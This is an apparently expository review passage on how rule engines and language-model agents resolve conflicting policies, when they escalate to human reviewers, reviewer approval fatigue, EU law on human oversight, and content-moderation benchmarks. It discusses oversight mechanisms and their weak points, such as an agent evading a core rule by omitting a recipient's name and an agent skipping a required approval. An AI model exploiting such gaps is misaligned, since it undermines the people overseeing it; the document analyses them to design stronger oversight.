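Joshi and colleagues designed the example to prevent what they call authority creep, in which staff gradually raise the limit on what an agent may do alone until nobody can say who approved the current limit. The example makes the limit part of the policy, so raising it is a recorded policy change.

Such a policy is easy to get wrong, and the printed rules also contain two errors. The permission's only condition is the treasury credential, and the policy denies whatever it does not explicitly permit. The agent therefore cannot make even a small routine payment without treasury approval, unless another policy allows it. The duty to report applies to every approved payment, although the accompanying text limits it to payments above a reporting threshold. Both errors make the policy stricter than intended,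 so someone would probably notice them quickly.

An error that wrongly permits an export would be harder to notice than one that wrongly blocks it, because no blocked user would complain. In the export example, the condition checks who issued the credential but not which dataset or export it covers, so a credential that the compliance authority issued for one harmless dataset would release every regulated dataset the organisation holds. The main argument against named priorities is that a new permission that outranks a prohibition can, in this way, allow what the prohibition should still block.

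AgenticRei applies a rule about a class of things to all its subclasses, so a ban on reading protected health information automatically covers genetic test results once someone has filed them under that class. Joshi and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one for prohibitions. But permissions and waivers also extend to subclasses, so anyone who can add a subclass of "exempt person" can waive reports without editing the payment policy.

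Organisations need exceptions, and named priorities have the advantage of limiting each one to a single prohibition. Permit-overrides would let the compliance permission defeat every ban it conflicted with. In AgenticRei, the permission defeats only the export ban, and a reviewer can find the line that sets this priority, as with the superiority relation.

The evidence for AgenticRei is limited. In preliminary measurements on one host, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than 1 millisecond for the query to the reasoning engine. This is fast enough to check every tool call, but it doesn't show that the decisions are right. AgenticRei doesn't yet verify credentials cryptographically. It only compares the stated issuer with a list, so it couldn't detect a forged credential. It issues duties reliably and tracks their deadlines, but it can't make an agent fulfil them.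 It also doesn't check rules for conflicts before deployment.

### A fixed ranking of kinds of norm

A system can also use a fixed ranking of kinds of norm, so that rule writers do not have to rank individual rules. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs a long-lived AI agent and ranks norms in a fixed hierarchy of 14 tiers. Ethical norms come first, with a priority of 6000, followed by legal norms at 5000. Lower tiers include physical safety (3500), professional ethics (2000) and etiquette (1000). Each norm also has a strength ("required", "ought" or "indifferent") and a label for whether it can be followed.

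Springdrift first scores how far a proposed action departs from the agent's standards. An action that scores below a threshold, 0.35 by default, goes ahead. For the rest, the system expresses the request as a set of norms and compares each of them with each norm that the operator has written for the agent. Six axioms decide each comparison:

1. A norm that is impossible to follow has no force.
2. A norm with the strength "indifferent" has no force.
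3. If the operator's norm is ethical and required, it always wins.
4. Otherwise, the norm in the higher tier wins.
5. Within a tier, the stronger norm wins.
6. If none of these axioms decides the matter, the two norms are compatible.

Eight further rules turn the outcomes into one of three verdicts: accept the action, reject it or have the agent modify it. For instance, the system rejects the action if a legal or ethical norm has prevailed over one from a lower tier, or if the score reaches a second threshold.

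Brady applies the rule about legal norms differently in the two worked examples. In the first, someone asks the agent to send a client a report that the operator has not reviewed. The operator's legal norm outranks the request, and the system rejects it. In the second, the request is to research European AI regulation for an internal briefing. The operator's legal norm again outranks the request, but the system accepts it. Brady explains that the rule applies only when a user's norm overrides the operator's, but that didn't happen in the first example either. As published, the rules would reject the harmless research task.

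Brady ran the calculus on all 7,056 pairs of possible norms. Every pair produced a result, repeated runs gave the same result, and strengthening a norm never weakened its position. These properties are useful in a decision procedure, but Brady acknowledges that they do not show its decisions are safe. The tests also did not reveal the inconsistency between the two examples.

A fixed ranking requires less work than named priorities and is less likely to leave gaps. A new company rule cannot override a legal one, however it is written, as long as someone has assigned it to the right tier. But the ranking cannot express exceptions within a tier. Rules r1 and r2 of the image policy are both platform rules of similar strength, so they would count as compatible under axiom 6, although one forbids what the other permits. The higher norm also always prevails over the more specific one, so the constitution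 would prevail in the case of Charlie and the Italian army.

### A fixed core with exceptions around it

"Most restrictive wins" protects prohibitions, while named priorities allow exceptions. A system can use both methods by putting a few prohibitions in a core that nothing outside it can override and letting the remaining rules override one another through named priorities. The hospital software of Wu and colleagues has this structure, with adjustable thresholds and one fixed rule about uncertainty.

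Bruns and Huth's language can place such a core over any existing policy. The engine consults the core first and uses the other policy only where the core is undefined. For the export request, the procedure could run as follows:

1. If a core rule forbids the export, for example because the recipient is under sanctions, the engine denies it.
2. If the engine cannot evaluate a core rule, for example because it doesn't know who the recipient is, it quarantines the export.
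3. If no core rule applies, the ordinary rules decide. The company's export ban is one of them, and a compliance credential can override it.

The second step is necessary because an agent could otherwise get around a core rule by leaving out the recipient's name. The engine would be unable to evaluate the rule, treat it as undefined, and apply the ordinary rules instead.

Under this design, no new rule outside the core can release an action that the core forbids, which is the most important guarantee of "most restrictive wins". Exceptions to the other rules still work. The main drawback is that every exception to a core prohibition has to be written into the prohibition itself. The core therefore suits prohibitions with few exceptions that are known in advance. The company's export ban does not belong there, because the compliance department will keep meeting unforeseen cases.

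The core is also fixed only if permission to edit it is restricted. If the compliance department can change it at will, the core is just another set of high-priority rules. Joshi and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how a subordinate authority could add to its parent's rules without being able to override them.

A core can contain absolute permissions as well as prohibitions. A company might include a rule that it may always disclose data under a court order. If a court orders disclosure to a recipient under sanctions, two core rules conflict. Bruns and Huth's construction then returns a conflict, which the ordinary rules cannot settle because they apply only where the core is undefined. The engine should escalate such a case to someone with authority over the core.

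## When a system should escalate to a person

An engine may need to escalate because two core rules contradict each other, because it cannot establish the facts, or because the action requires a person's approval regardless of the engine's confidence.

| Reason to escalate | Example | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain facts | The caption on a graphic news photograph may be sarcastic | A better judgement of whether it celebrates the violence |
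| Rules in conflict | r1 and r2 both apply and nobody has ranked them | A decision about which rule prevails |
| Required authority | A 450-dollar refund exceeds the agent's 300-dollar limit | Approval |

Probability applies only to uncertainty about the facts. An engine can establish with certainty that a photograph is both graphic and news and still have no basis for deciding whether r1 or r2 prevails. A moderator can't resolve that conflict by studying the photograph for longer, but ranking the two rules once settles every later case of the same kind. Similarly, the refund needs a manager's approval even if the customer is plainly entitled to it.

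A system can resolve some uncertainty about facts without a person. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) say an agent should retrieve a better source when one is stale or missing, and ask what a request means when it is ambiguous. They reserve escalation mainly for missing permissions, conflicts between policies and irreversible actions outside the agent's role. Uncertainty about facts also justifies escalation when no better data is expected and a person can judge the existing data better than the software can, for example when deciding whether a message is sarcastic.

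### The cost of a review

Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rules. Suppose that wrongly allowing an item costs 10, wrongly denying one costs 4, and a review costs 1. The expected costs are:

- **Allow**: 10p
- **Deny**: 4(1 − p)
- **Escalate**: 1

Suppose wrongly allowing an item has a loss of 10, wrongly denying one has a loss of 4, and human review has a loss of 1. If p is the probability that the item should be denied, escalating has a lower expected loss than allowing when 10p > 1, or p > 0.10. It has a lower expected loss than denying when 4(1 − p) > 1, or p < 0.75. The engine should therefore allow items below 0.10, deny items above 0.75 and escalate the rest. In general, if the three losses are a, d and r, the engine should escalate when p is between r/a and 1 − r/d.

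This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes, where either error carries a penalty of 1 and rejection a penalty of c. The classifier decides unless the probability lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the classifier makes the same decision at probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

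The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose they miss 5 per cent of violations and wrongly deny 12.5 per cent of acceptable items. Their errors then add 10 × 0.05 × p + 4 × 0.125 × (1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The cost of a review rises to 1.5 and the band shrinks:

| Cost of a review | Allow below | Deny above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.625 |
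| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| more than 2.86 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

In the last row, escalation is never worthwhile. Without a reviewer, the expected cost of the better choice is highest when allowing and denying have equal expected costs, which happens when 10p = 4(1 − p), at p ≈ 0.286. Either choice then has an expected cost of about 2.86, so no review is worth more than that. In Chow's version with equal error costs of 1, the corresponding limit is 0.5, as *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes.

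According to the same survey, Chow's rule is unsuitable when the probabilities are estimated from data, as a classifier's always are. If a classifier gives p = 0.05 for a group of posts but 20 per cent of them break the rules, the engine allows them all. The average loss is then 2 per post, twice the loss from a review. An engineer therefore has to check how often items with a given score break the rules before setting thresholds.

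### Waiting times and capacity

While an item waits for review, the engine can leave it live or quarantine it. Suppose a violating post does 2 units of harm per hour until it reaches the full 10, and an acceptable post loses 0.5 units of value per hour offline until it has lost all 4. If p is the probability that the post violates the rules, the expected loss per hour is 2p if the post stays up and 0.5(1 − p) if it is held, so the engine should quarantine it when p is above 0.2. The engine may have to quarantine an agent's action. It can't leave a payment "live" while a manager considers it, because the payment would already have gone out.

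Delay also makes escalation less worthwhile. If reviews take four hours, the expected loss from holding a post for review is 1 + 2(1 − p), and the band of p in which escalation is worthwhile shrinks from 0.10–0.75 to 0.25–0.50. If reviews take more than 5.2 hours, the engine should decide every case itself. These thresholds apply only to uncertain facts, so an agent must still stay within its refund limit when a manager is slow to respond.

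The wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. Suppose cases arrive at random and one reviewer completes 30 an hour on average, with widely varying review times. A standard formula from queueing theory gives an average time from arrival to decision of 1/(30 − n) hours, where n is the number of arrivals per hour. That is 10 minutes for 24 cases an hour, 20 minutes for 27 and an hour for 29. If 30 or more cases arrive per hour, the backlog grows without limit.

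Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, show the same effect in a simulation of Facebook's review system. In their example, moving one queue of posts to reviewers in Texas raises their workload by about 3 per cent, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours out of 1,660 available. The reviewers go from 96.4 to 99.6 per cent busy, and the average time to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. Facebook disguised some of the paper's figures to protect company data, so the example is better evidence of the pattern than of real waiting times.

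A platform that can't hire more reviewers has to escalate fewer cases, which it can do by raising r in the cost rule until the number of escalations fits the reviewers' capacity. This first removes the cases near the edges of the band, where a review saves least. A review that costs 1 saves 0.2 at p = 0.12, compared with 1.86 at p = 0.286.

### Learning when to defer

"Learning to defer" methods train a system to choose between making a prediction and passing the case to an expert. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), early methods learned the predictor and the deferral rule together from a fixed set of labelled examples. Later ones learn a deferral rule for an existing model. Neither approach accounts for a queue that fills up as the system defers.

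Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study that problem for platforms. They cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds on a post's expected harm and send whatever falls between them to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why this wastes reviewers' time:

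- **Averages hide variation.** A type of post with borderline average harm may contain only mild posts, so mistakes about it cost little. Another type may be safe on average but include a few very harmful posts that only a reviewer would catch.
- **The workload varies.** Thresholds that suit a quiet night produce long queues when posts surge or reviewers are absent.

Their alternative compares the expected loss from letting the software decide on a new post, over the time people will view it, with the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The system sends the post to review if the expected loss, after weighting, is larger. They prove that the average loss from using only software or only people grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay relevant, whereas under their rule it grows only with the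 square root of that time.

Saketos and colleagues derive a similar threshold for a language model that answers questions with the help of experts. Their main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to an expert review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. Without a queue, the model would follow Chow's reasoning and defer any question it had less than a 75 per cent chance of answering correctly. But the experts complete a review in only 35 per cent of rounds. The expected wait lowers the threshold to at most about 69 per cent, and it falls further as the queue grows.

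A system that learns from its reviewers also gets no feedback on the answers it accepts, because nobody checks them. If it overestimates its accuracy on one type of question, it stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. To address this, Saketos and colleagues use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions.

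The experiments also show that a confidence score can mislead. Saketos and colleagues had two small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the agreement among the answers as the score. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers were right only 79 per cent of the time for the larger model and 68 per cent for the smaller. A system that used the score without correcting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. It was competitive on the mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to correctness. Stronger models may have more reliable scores, but an engineer would have to measure that for each kind of decision.

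Both papers assume that reviewers are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets a reviewer's performance vary with the number of cases they have already handled. The system considers this workload when deciding whether to defer the next case.

### Authority and delegation envelopes

The cost rule can't fully represent a need for authority. If a company sets the cost of a wrong payment at 10,000 and the cost of a review at 1, the engine still allows any payment with p below 0.0001, so a payment can go through without review if the classifier's confidence is high enough. A company that wants a manager to answer for every large payment needs a rule that assigns those decisions to a manager, whatever the value of p.

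Armesto and Kolb propose stating such rules in advance as a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if the agent has understood the task, has admissible evidence, is using a permitted method and has the authority to act. In their example, an agent has to rebook a trip because an employee's meeting has moved. The agent may rebook without asking if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must escalate an international trip or one with a visa risk. The company approves the rule once instead of approving each routine booking.

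An agent is often unsure whether the four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb also define a version in which the probability that all four hold must reach a threshold that rises with the severity of the action. The threshold can be set using the cost rule, which gives a required confidence of 1 − r/a, where r is the cost of a review and a is the cost of an error. If a review costs 1, the required confidence is 90 per cent when an error costs 10 and 99 per cent when it costs 100.

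However, this version treats authority as one more uncertain fact. An agent that is 99.5 per cent sure a manager has approved a payment could make the payment even if no manager has approved it. It would be safer to require a record of the approval and apply the threshold only to the other three conditions.

An envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. A company may let the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not approve a payment whose instructions they drafted. An engine that checks each action separately wouldn't detect a violation of this rule. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence, but their paper is conceptual and doesn't test any of these ideas on a working system.

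### What an escalation tells the reviewer

A reviewer can act on an escalation only if it explains what is unresolved. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) measured this on synthetic banking cases, such as credit approvals and fraud alerts. The study ran 300 cases per condition through the language model Llama 3.1 70B. In one condition, the model had only a written policy. In the other, ordinary code also decided the clear-cut cases and checked the model's reasoning.

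Each deferral received a score from 0 to 1 for whether it names details of the case, whether it explains why those details prevent a decision, and whether it states what would resolve the case. A deferral counts as vacuous if either of the first two scores is below 0.3. The overall information score is the cube root of the product of all three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. One deferral from the experiment only called for further review because of "the complexity of the situation" and mentioned unspecified risk factors. It scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, which gives an information score of 0.28, and it counts as vacuous because its first score is below 0.3.

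With only the written policy, 27 per cent of deferrals were vacuous. Adding the code reduced this to 7.4 per cent and raised the average information score from 0.30 to 0.77. The improvement came from the code's deferrals, which use templates that cite the exact value and threshold and which automatically received perfect scores. The model's own deferrals did not improve, and about 41 per cent of those it still wrote in this setup were vacuous.

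The difference between 27 and 7.4 per cent was not statistically significant (p = 0.162), because the model with only a written policy deferred so rarely. It was significant when the researchers removed information from the cases. The scoring relies on a checklist of features such as length and connecting phrases like "due to", and no human reviewer tested whether a high score made a case easier to decide. Even so, when a fixed rule triggers an escalation, the engine should fill in the message itself, because it already has the value, the threshold and the conditions that would change the result.

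In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents in a supermarket supply chain check their own actions against written rules. The agents were to escalate any action that was prohibited, irreversible or of uncertain status.

The test had four scenarios with ten phrasings each:

| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | proceed | 10 of 10 |
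| Submit a 45,000-dollar order | escalate | 9 of 10 |
| Contact an unverified supplier | choose a verified one | 9 of 10 |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | escalate | 10 of 10 |

Bandara and colleagues report 95 per cent accuracy and no false escalations. The agent escalated 19 of the 20 cases it should have. It missed one of the 45,000-dollar orders, although a rule required human approval above 10,000 dollars and a single line of ordinary code would have enforced that rule every time.

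The agents made no false escalations, but this is also weak evidence because only 20 runs gave them a chance to escalate needlessly. Those runs were rewordings of just two scenarios, and even if they were independent, zero errors in 20 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Escalating the right case achieves little if the reviewer approves it without examining it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

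Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how well people catch dangerous commands. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it used to ask for permission before most commands. In the study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request per session to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The share who refused was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

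Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of permission requests, but this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which is more telling. They may pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones, though plans also give them more to disagree with.

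If reviewers never wrongly deny anything but catch only a share s of violations, the cost rule gives a review an expected cost of 1 + 10p(1 − s). With the costs used above, s must be above 0.35 for there to be any value of p at which review has a lower expected cost than both allowing and denying. At a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, either allowing or denying would have a lower expected cost than escalating for every item.

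Other evidence is less bleak. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. Half of them had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, apparently to save effort. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the other half. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

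The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Human reviewers may therefore miss many errors in moderation, where they often have to judge whether a caption meets a policy's definition of celebrating violence.

Most of these participants had no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Where studies of experts doing realistic work did find the bias, it was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A trained moderator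 may therefore do much better than Anthropic's testers, but a moderator who reviews hundreds of near-identical cases a day works under the conditions in which the testers' performance fell.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Requiring reasons in both cases removes the incentive to agree that Beck and colleagues found, because agreeing no longer takes less work. Managers can limit workloads and audit a sample of approvals. They can also insert known violations into the queue, as Anthropic did, to measure what share reviewers catch. They need that rate to decide whether escalation is worthwhile.

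### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

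Having a person merely click "approve" does not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. By that standard, a reviewer who has ten seconds per case or no power to overrule the engine doesn't provide meaningful oversight.

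The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judgment matters for any system that sends a reviewer a score or a recommended verdict. If reviewers nearly always follow the score, calculating it may legally count as making the decision. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this, since the scores may be good. But a company that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 needs evidence that its reviewers sometimes decide differently and have the time and information to do so.

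Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

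These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them in July. According to *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (Data Protection Report, 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Ordinary content moderation and customer refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 will not require human oversight of most of those decisions even then. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to them if they affect a person seriously enough, such as when a platform closes an account that someone depends on for a living.

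## Graded measures in content moderation

A platform can do several things with a post besides publishing or removing it. Some of these measures correspond to one of the four verdicts, while others make sense only as separate verdicts on several actions.

| Measure | Effect | Closest verdict | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning screen | viewers click through to see the post | allow, with a duty to show the screen | the fit is good |
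| Age limit | adults see the post and minors don't | allow for adults, deny for minors | the verdict depends on the viewer as well as the post |
| Reduced reach | the post stays up, but the platform recommends it less | none | the post takes effect only in part |
| Demonetisation | the post stays up but earns its author nothing | allow for the post, deny for the payment | one post needs two verdicts |
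| Holding for review | the post waits for a moderator | quarantine and escalate | without a deadline, it can become a silent denial |
| Account suspension | the author can't post | deny for every new post | the content of the new posts plays no part |

Reduced reach fits the four verdicts worst. The post is available to anyone who has the link, so the platform hasn't denied it, but few people will come across it. In *An end to shadow banning?*, the legal scholar Leerssen points out that users can see that a post is gone or an account suspended, whereas demotion can escape their notice. In this respect, demotion resembles the silent discard of an e-mail.

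Deontic rules can represent part of this measure if they treat publishing and recommending as separate actions. A rule such as "borderline ⇒O ¬recommend" forbids the platform from recommending a borderline post without affecting the permission to publish it. But many platforms lower a post's ranking by degrees, which a rule that simply forbids recommending can't represent. The rule would have to state the amount, for example "borderline ⇒O halve the ranking score".

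The measures also can't all be ranked by severity. Removal is harsher than a warning screen, but an age limit reduces the author's audience and demonetisation reduces the author's income, so neither is clearly harsher than the other. If one rule requires an age limit and another requires demonetisation, the platform can apply both. An engine that kept only the most restrictive measure would have to drop one of them arbitrarily.

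A milder measure is suitable only if it prevents the harm. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* contrasts two kinds of manipulated media. The Board favoured labelling a doctored video of President Biden because the harm lay in misleading viewers, which a label corrects. It required the removal of sexual deepfakes because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the images, whether or not they know the images are fake.

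Suspensions usually depend on earlier verdicts. Each removal can count as a strike against the account, and the Board warns that automated removals can accumulate quickly enough to get the account disabled. Strikes are facts in later suspension decisions, so a platform that reverses a removal also has to reconsider any suspension that relied on it.

### Restrictions and appeals under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) generally requires a platform to give the affected user its reasons for most of these measures, so it can't lawfully demote a post in secret. Article 17, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies when a platform restricts content as illegal or contrary to its terms. It covers removal, disabled access, demotion and any other restriction of visibility, as well as restrictions on payments and the suspension of services or accounts.

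Users can complain to the platform about such a decision. The first decision may be fully automatic, but Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". An appeal therefore turns a deny verdict into an escalate verdict. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording allows staff to supervise the process at a higher level without examining every complaint. On that reading, software could still decide most appeals, and the evidence on reviewers who approve by habit would also apply to the supervisors.

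According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving large platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Neither number is an error rate, because people rarely take a case to a dispute body unless they think they can win, and most users never complain at all.

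Platforms also send their reasons, without personal data, to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. It shows about 3.8 billion statements of reasons from 367 platforms over 180 days, or 21 million a day. Platforms reported 43 per cent of these decisions as fully automated. The most common restrictions were disabling access to content and removing it.

The 43 per cent is easy to misread, for three reasons:

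- **It covers only restrictions.** A post that the software checks and leaves up produces no statement, so the share of all moderation decisions that software makes alone is unknown.
- **Shops dominate the count.** Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a dashboard built on the same data, shows that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.
- **Platforms report inconsistently.** *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram declared extensive full automation in their own transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database.

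*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) lists separate database fields for whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. A post that a classifier finds and a moderator removes counts as automated only in the detection field.

### A ban with an exception for awareness

Meta's rules on nudity have the same defeasible form as the image policy. As the Oversight Board describes them, they generally prohibit uncovered female nipples but allow them for educational or medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness:

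> n1: uncovered nipple ⇒O ¬publish
>
> n2: uncovered nipple, breast cancer awareness ⇒P publish
>
> n2 > n1

In one of the Board's first cases, a user in Brazil posted an image on Instagram with eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed nipples. A nudity classifier removed it, although the image had "Breast Cancer" written in Portuguese at the top. The software had not established that the condition of n2 was met, so n1 applied unopposed, even though n2 clearly ranked above n1.

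Meta then improved Instagram's detection of text and other signs that an image concerns breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, human reviewers received an extra 2,500 posts that Instagram would previously have removed. When the exception might apply, the software changed the verdict from deny to escalate and left the decision to a reviewer. Escalation is the right response when a person can supply the missing fact.

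The post's author can sometimes supply the context too. The Board recommends that platforms let people who appeal explain it, for instance by saying that a post is satire or condemns what it shows. Asking takes little effort and provides information about the conditions on which exceptions depend. Some users will lie about their purpose, so the explanation should count as evidence for n2, not proof.

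### Testing whether models can apply such policies

Some platforms now consider giving the written policy to a language model and letting it decide. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tested how well models that read both images and text can do this. They took public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, and broke them into 93 small rules. Experts then marked 92 relations between the rules, of four types:

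- **Override**: one rule supersedes another's effect, as n2 does with n1.
- **Gating**: one rule must hold before another applies. For example, a ban may apply only if the author shares the content to celebrate violence.
- **Threshold**: one rule shifts the boundary of another, for example by allowing content with a warning label.
- **Independent**: both rules matter, but neither affects the other.

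The benchmark has 2,166 cases, each an image with text. The evidence is enough for a decision in 918 cases, but not in the other 1,248, where the outcome depends on the post's audience or purpose. Ten models attempted four tasks, scored mainly by macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

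| Task | Best model | Score | Two human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules a case satisfies | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules relate | Gemini-3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Tell whether the evidence is enough | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the missing context is added | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| Get every version of the same case right | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4 | 84.2 |

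The last row is a stricter score for the fourth task, and it matters most for exceptions. A model may rightly accept an image for a medical audience but wrongly accept it for children too. On this score, the model gets credit only if its decision changes whenever the context should change it.

Training a model to detect harmful content did not teach it how exceptions work. LLaVAGuard-7B, a safety model, had the highest score on rules about visible content (83.7) but scored 0 on override relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 62.4 on visible content and 38.2 on override relations. This weakness is less serious for a platform that has already written down which rules override others, because the model then only has to establish the facts, although even the best model scored 22 points below the experts on that task.

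Deciding when to escalate was also hard. On the third task, GPT-5.4 scored 51.7 and Gemini-3.1 scored 38.6, while random guessing would score about 50. Giving GPT-5.4 the rule structure lowered its score by 3.8 points. GPT-5.4 seems unable to distinguish cases that can be settled from cases that can't. It was right on only 10.6 per cent of cases that could not be settled from the text, the image or the pair, and on only 16.2 per cent of cases that could be settled from any one of the three. Lu and colleagues suggest, based on the first figure, that strong models force a decision when they should wait, but a model that always forced a decision would have got all of the second group right.

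### Several violations and changing rules

A post can break more than one rule, and the rules differ from place to place. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on both problems, using only English text.

The first part has 1,400 texts and 12 types of violation. Of the 980 texts that break a rule, 81 per cent break at least two. Models found the common violations and missed the rare ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.79 when every label counted equally, but 0.54 when every type of violation counted equally. On a platform with graded measures, a missed violation can lead to the wrong sanction. If insults lead to reduced reach and the promotion of drugs leads to removal, a model that detects only the insult in a text containing both will reduce the text's reach instead of removing it.

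In the second part, models judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, which allowed anything they didn't forbid. The shopping rules, for example, forbid insults in reviews, while the esports rules allow general insults in chat but forbid insults about gender. Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of 0.77 on the shopping rules, 0.56 on the esports rules and 0.48 on the rules for a coding forum. Dong and colleagues conclude that safety training leads models to flag offensive language even where the rules permit it.

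That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it. The esports rules permit general insults, which are the most common violation in the data, with 591 instances. The esports version therefore has fewer real violations to find, so the same number of false alarms lowers the score more. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03.

The reference labels are also a weakness. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o produced them, and people settled only the cases on which all three disagreed. These models were also among those tested, so they may have scored higher because the labels partly reflect their own judgements.

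### The "never moderate" baseline

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. One of its datasets, PluRule, contains pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that breaks a rule of its community and one that complies with it. A system must name the broken rule or say that none was broken.

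A system that never moderates anything gets 50 per cent right. The others did little better:

| System | All answers right | Violations matched to the right rule | Compliant comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 High, comment only | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Jev, written rules | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, written rules and past cases | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
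| Jev, past cases only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |

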